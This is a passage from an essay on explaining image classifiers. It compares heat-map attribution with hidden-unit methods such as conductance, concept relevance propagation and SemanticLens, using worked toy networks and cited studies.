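Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, makes a similar point about a program that scores loan applications. A rejected applicant wants to know which facts counted, such as a low income, and an auditor wants to know whether a foreign birthplace raised the risk score. Neither needs to know how the program stores these facts. Zednik calls this "looking out" at the world instead of "looking inside" the system. He also retells a story, probably apocryphal, about a network that learned to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones by the weather in the photographs.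 A heat map highlighting the clouds would be reason enough to distrust that network.

There is also a formal argument. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, count it as a fault in an attribution method if it draws different maps for two networks that behave identically. The small network used earlier to compare attribution methods has such a twin. It computes

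F = 2y₁ + y₂, with y₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and y₂ = x₂.

Since ReLU(t) = t + ReLU(−t) for any number t, the same function can also be written as

F = 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 2z − 2, with z = ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂).

The unit y₁ is active when both inputs are bright, and z is active when both are dark. The two versions give the same output for every pair of inputs, and integrated gradients attributes 1 to x₁ and 2 to x₂ in both. If the difference between y₁ and z never affects the output, it is hard to see why a user should care about it.

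The weak point of heat maps is the inference from a highlighted region to the network's reason for its answer. Zednik accepts that a heat map explains why a network gave its answer only if the highlighted pixels look like something a person recognises. For example, he takes a map in the shape of a handwritten 2 to show that the network answers "2" because the image depicts a 2. But Adebayo and colleagues got digit-shaped maps from a network that had never learned to recognise digits, so the shape alone is poor evidence of the network's reason.

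### The case for looking inside

The same pair of networks also supports the opposite view. Switching off y₁ in the first version lowers the output at (1, 1) from 3 to 1. Switching off z in the second version leaves the output at (1, 1) at 3 but lowers the output at (0, 0) from 0 to −2. Anyone repairing a network needs to know which version they have, and they can't learn this from any input attribution.

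In practice, "identical behaviour" also tends to mean identical behaviour on the images tested. Leavitt and Morcos define it as the same outputs across a data set. One network might recognise wolves by the shape of the muzzle and another by its colour. The two could have the same outputs and heat maps for every photograph in a data set, but disagree about a wolf with a muzzle of an unusual colour. Telling them apart requires examining a unit or direction, or experimenting on the image.

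Lengerich, Konam and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks via Input Resampling*, prefer hidden units because explanations in input features give no straightforward way to debug a network. They made 50 slightly noisy copies of a photograph, looked for units whose activations rose and fell with the output, and traced the top five units in each of several layers back to patches of the image. They tested this on a network that detects people. On five test images, 93% of the patches contained part of the person. However, a ranking that used only the network's weights, and so picked the same units for every photograph, reached 94%, so the test can't show that the method found the right units. The method also ends by returning to the image, because a list of unit numbers would have meant little to anyone.

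### Different questions from different people

Zednik thinks both sides are right about different questions. He borrows a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr, who argued that a system like the brain needs explaining at three levels. Zednik divides these levels into four questions and matches the questions to the people who ask them.

| Question | Applied to an image classifier | Method | Who mostly asks |
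|---|---|---|---|
| What does it do? | Which answer follows from which image? | Heat maps | Operators |
| Why does it do that? | Which regularity in the world does it follow? | Heat maps, if the region is recognisable | People who act on the answers, are subject to them or audit them |
| How does it do it? | Which steps lead from image to answer? | Identifying and altering hidden units | Developers |
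| Where does it happen? | Which hardware carries out the steps? | Sometimes the same | Developers, occasionally auditors |

"Where" refers to a location in the network, not in the image. Zednik adds that hidden units answer the "how" question only if a few of them are responsible for most of the network's behavior. He requires a detector to respond reliably to its pattern, to be nearly the only part of the network that does, and to affect the output. This is far stricter than network dissection's definition, and few of the units described so far would meet it.

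He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) apply Marr's scheme from neuroscience to neural networks, arguing that "no level alone paints a complete picture". Biologists, for example, mapped every neuron and connection in a tiny worm, but the map did not explain how the worm behaves. He, Achterberg and colleagues also argue that findings at one level constrain the others. If a heat map puts all the weight on the snow while ablation shows that only the muzzle units matter, at least one result is wrong or incomplete, and researchers should find out which.

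This seems the most sensible of the three positions, but it can make the problem look easier than it is. Assigning a method to a question does not show that the method answers it correctly, and an applicant who is owed a reason is not helped by a map that misrepresents which input features the network used. The questions also overlap. A doctor who asks why a network classified a mole as malignant may want to know whether it used the colour or the outline, and in Zednik's scheme, answering that could require a developer's methods.

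### What would show that an explanation is wrong?

Leavitt and Morcos criticise both camps for relying on pictures that give a feeling of understanding. One of their examples, from Ferenc Huszár, is a unit that responds to random noise, which looks like static on a television. Searching for the single best image for this unit may produce a plain grey square, because grey is the average of all the noise images, even though almost none of them looks like it. An image can therefore solve the optimisation problem correctly and still be a very poor guide to what the unit responds to.

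Their remedy is to state claims that an experiment could refute. They start with an untestable claim, that selective neurons are "the foundation" of a network's function, and improve it in steps. The final version predicts that ablating units selective for curves will lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to how selective the units are. It also includes a rival hypothesis that the network relies on combinations of units, in which case removing a curve direction spread over several units should do more damage than removing single units.

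They praise *GAN Dissection*, which switched units off and checked whether objects disappeared, so they object to untested claims about units, not to looking inside the network. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) agrees that methods based on interventions come closer to this standard. It adds that a refutable claim about a fault needs a stable unit, predictable effects and clear criteria for success. Dictionary elements that change when the autoencoder is retrained do not meet the first requirement.

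Labels for the concepts a network has learned can also be wrong or ambiguous. In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, Räz (2023) discusses concepts that a network picks up without training labels for them, such as "airplane" in a network trained to recognise hangars. He applies two old problems from philosophy to such concepts. The first is the "bad lot" problem, that the best label on a list may be false because the true one is missing. Letting people choose their own words avoids this problem but not the second, W. V. O. Quine's indeterminacy of reference. Where a person sees an airplane, the network may respond to a shiny tube with horizontal bars, and photographs of airplanes fit both descriptions.

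Räz suggests checking whether several imperfect methods agree. He considers synthetic preferred images and TCAV independent enough for this, since only the first depends on an optimiser. But by his own account, both require a person to infer a meaning from a limited set of pictures. If all the pictures look like airplanes, the methods will agree on "airplane" and no one will notice the tube. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) takes a more sceptical view than Räz of whether such methods show that single units store human concepts at all. For this unit, a few photographs of shiny tubes that aren't airplanes would be more informative than another method applied to the same pictures.

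### How much there is to inspect

VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers, with between 64 and 512 units each and 4,224 in total. Someone who spent a minute on each unit would need about 70 hours to label them all, but would only have to do it once. A heat map takes perhaps ten seconds to read, but every photograph needs a new one. At those speeds, which are only guesses, labelling the whole network takes as long as reading about 25,000 heat maps. Labelling could therefore save time for a company that processes millions of images, but not for a doctor with one patient.

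Inspecting a unit may take more than a minute. *Learned Features* calculates that showing eight photographs for each unit of Inception V1, plus one preferred image each for strong and negative activation, would require more than 50,000 images. Many of the resulting labels would be of little use. In the last convolutional layer of a VGG network trained on ImageNet, network dissection found no matching concept for 193 of the 512 units and labelled another 91 "dog".

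The units also have to be relabeled after retraining, because a unit can start responding to a different concept. Even a complete list of labels doesn't explain the network's prediction for a particular photograph, because someone still has to work out which units mattered for it.

### Attribution through the units

Conductance does this last step. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, start from integrated gradients and ask how much of each pixel's attribution passes through a given unit. An input can affect the score only through the units of the next layer, so its gradient is a sum with one term per unit. Conductance keeps a single term and adds it up along the line from the baseline to the image:

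Condᵢ(y) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y)(∂y/∂xᵢ) dα.

Here y is the unit and i the input feature. Adding the results for all input features gives the unit's total.

In the small network, y₁ stays at zero for the first half of the line from the baseline (0, 0) to the input (1, 1), so neither input contributes anything through y₁ there. Over the second half, each input raises y₁ at a rate of 1 and y₁ raises F at a rate of 2, so each input contributes ½ × 1 × 2 = 1 through y₁. The other unit, y₂, copies x₂, so x₂ contributes 1 through y₂ and x₁ contributes nothing.

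| | Through y₁ | Through y₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From x₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| From x₂ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The right-hand column contains the input attributions, and the bottom row divides the same output of 3 between the units. The cells in the middle show what the totals don't, which is that everything x₁ contributes passes through a unit that x₂ also feeds. A network that simply added x₁ and 2x₂, using one unit for each, would have no shared unit.

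Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on an Inception network with 5,484 filters. For each of 100 ImageNet photographs, they removed the filters with the highest conductance until the network changed its answer. This took 3.7 filters on average and never more than 16. When they chose filters by an earlier measure, internal influence, removing the top ten changed the answer for only 5 of the 100 photographs. So a person may need to look at only a few of the network's thousands of units to explain its answer for one photograph.

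They also checked whether high-conductance filters are informative about a class. They chose filters using 30 images per class, then trained a simple classifier on those filters to tell five classes apart. With five filters, the classifier averaged 69% accuracy over four sets of classes, compared with 57% for filters chosen by gradient times activation and 47% for filters chosen by activation alone. Activation does badly partly because it is never negative after a ReLU, so it can't distinguish a unit that supports an answer from one that counts against it.

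Conductance measures how important a unit is, not what it represents. Dhamdhere and colleagues looked at the pixels that activated some important filters and described one filter as responding to glare and another to red regions. Those descriptions need the same checks as any other label for a unit.

The method also depends on the baseline. In the version of the small network with the unit z, the conductances are 2 for the unit that copies x₁, 3 for the unit that copies x₂ and −2 for z. But z is inactive at (1, 1), so switching it off there changes nothing. Its conductance is −2 because it was active at the baseline and became inactive on the way to (1, 1), not because it lowers the score at (1, 1).

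Conductance partly solves one of the problems with complete attributions. The network H, which adds 4x₁ − 8 × ReLU(x₁ − 0.5) to F, has the same input attributions as F but responds differently to small edits. Its conductances reveal the addition, because the two extra units get 4 and −4, which cancel out in the input attributions. But consider another network,

K = F + 4x₁ + 4 × ReLU(1 − 2x₁) − 4.

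Its extra units also get 4 and −4. Darkening x₁ from 1 to 0.9 raises H from 3 to 3.2 and lowers K from 3 to 2.4, so even the attributions for every unit don't determine which way the score will move.

### A heat map for each unit

Concept relevance propagation splits up the heat map itself. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, build it on layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the score and passes it backwards through the network. Each unit j divides its share Rⱼ among the units i that feed it, in proportion to what each one contributed:

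share from j to i = (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ,

where aᵢ is the activation of unit i, wᵢⱼ is the weight between the two units and zⱼ is the sum of all such products for unit j. Carried back to the pixels, the shares form an ordinary heat map. To get the map for one unit, the program sets the shares of all other units in its layer to zero before continuing.

In the small network, y₁ starts with 2 and y₂ with 1. If the rule ignores constants, y₁'s map gives 1 to each input and y₂'s gives 1 to x₂, the same values as conductance. If the rule treats the constant −1 in y₁ as another input, the constant receives −2 and y₁'s map gives 2 to each input. Maps can therefore differ because of how the rule treats constants, which viewers aren't shown.

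Achtibat and colleagues also show what a unit responds to by using the images in which it contributed most to a chosen answer, rather than those that activate it most. For a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, an ordinary heat map highlighted mainly the head. Separate maps for individual units distinguished a unit for red spots from one for black eyes there, and showed that units for dots on the bird's body mattered most. The researchers acknowledge that these names are their own reading of the example images.

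Achtibat and colleagues' most useful result concerns a watermark in a photograph of a safe. An ordinary heat map highlighted a band across the middle of the photograph, where there was faint white writing. Several units in the tenth of a VGG-16's 13 convolutional layers responded to this writing. They appeared to detect white strokes, judging by the images that activated them most, but the images in which they contributed most showed written characters. The researchers switched off the 20 most relevant units one after another and concluded that the watermark helped the network recognise the safe but was not decisive.

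They then searched for other classes that relied on one of these units, number 361. Photographs of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers had similar watermarks, many of them hard to see. The heat map had revealed a false cue in one photograph, and the unit led them to the same cue in other classes. This would have been much harder with either method alone. The unit also responded to a puma's whiskers and to spiders' webs, which are legitimate cues, so deleting it could make the network worse at recognising those classes.

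Another case shows that units with similar activations can have different roles. Four units responded to buttons or keys. For a photograph of a remote control, the two that preferred round buttons counted in favour of the correct answer, while one that preferred keyboard layouts counted against it. For a laptop, the signs of these contributions were nearly reversed. From activation maps alone, the units would have seemed redundant.

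Achtibat and colleagues ran one of the few experiments that gave people heat maps and unit explanations for the same task. Participants had to say whether a black border around a photograph had influenced the network.

| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Concept relevance propagation | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

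The advantage is large, but participants knew which cue to look for, and the researchers were testing their own method. People also rated that method's explanations the least clear of the five kinds in the study. They were most confident with integrated gradients, even though they did little better than guessing with it.

### Searching the units

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) aims to reduce the amount of inspection a person has to do. A second model, the "semantic expert", is trained on several kinds of data, such as images and text, and represents each unit of the studied network as a vector. The 4,224 units of VGG-16 would become 4,224 vectors in a database that a person can search instead of reading through. The database can also link the units to training images and to the network's predictions, and it can be used to compare networks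 with different designs or training.

In a case like the watermark, this could let an auditor first search for units related to writing and then find the classes that use them, without having to come across a suspicious heat map. Like TCAV, though, a search finds only what someone thinks to look for. The result also depends on the second model, so a concept that model represents poorly may be matched to the wrong units.

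### Do the weaknesses carry over?

Combining the methods removes some weaknesses. Separate maps for each unit show more than where the network looked, and choosing example images by how much the unit contributed to the answer avoids labelling it from images in which it had no effect. Other weaknesses remain. Achtibat and colleagues state that their method inherits the assumptions of layer-wise relevance propagation, which does poorly in tests that randomise a network's weights. Its defenders dispute what such tests prove, but splitting the map by unit does not resolve the doubt.

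The combined methods also mostly treat each unit as one concept. *Ensuring medical AI safety* calls this "a common assumption", particularly for layers near the output. Achtibat and colleagues accept that groups of units generally encode concepts together, yet most of their analyses examine one unit at a time. The formulas don't require single units. Conductance, for instance, could be calculated for a dictionary element, though the explanation would then depend on how the dictionary was trained.

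Errors in labels can add up too. Raters found that 71% of the labels for units in AlexNet's fifth layer fit. If an explanation names four units, and each label independently has that chance of fitting, all four fit only about a quarter of the time. A separate heat map for each unit helps viewers catch some of these errors, for example when the "lamp" unit's map lies over a vase. It doesn't help when the right and wrong labels describe the same place, such as the colour of a muzzle and its shape.
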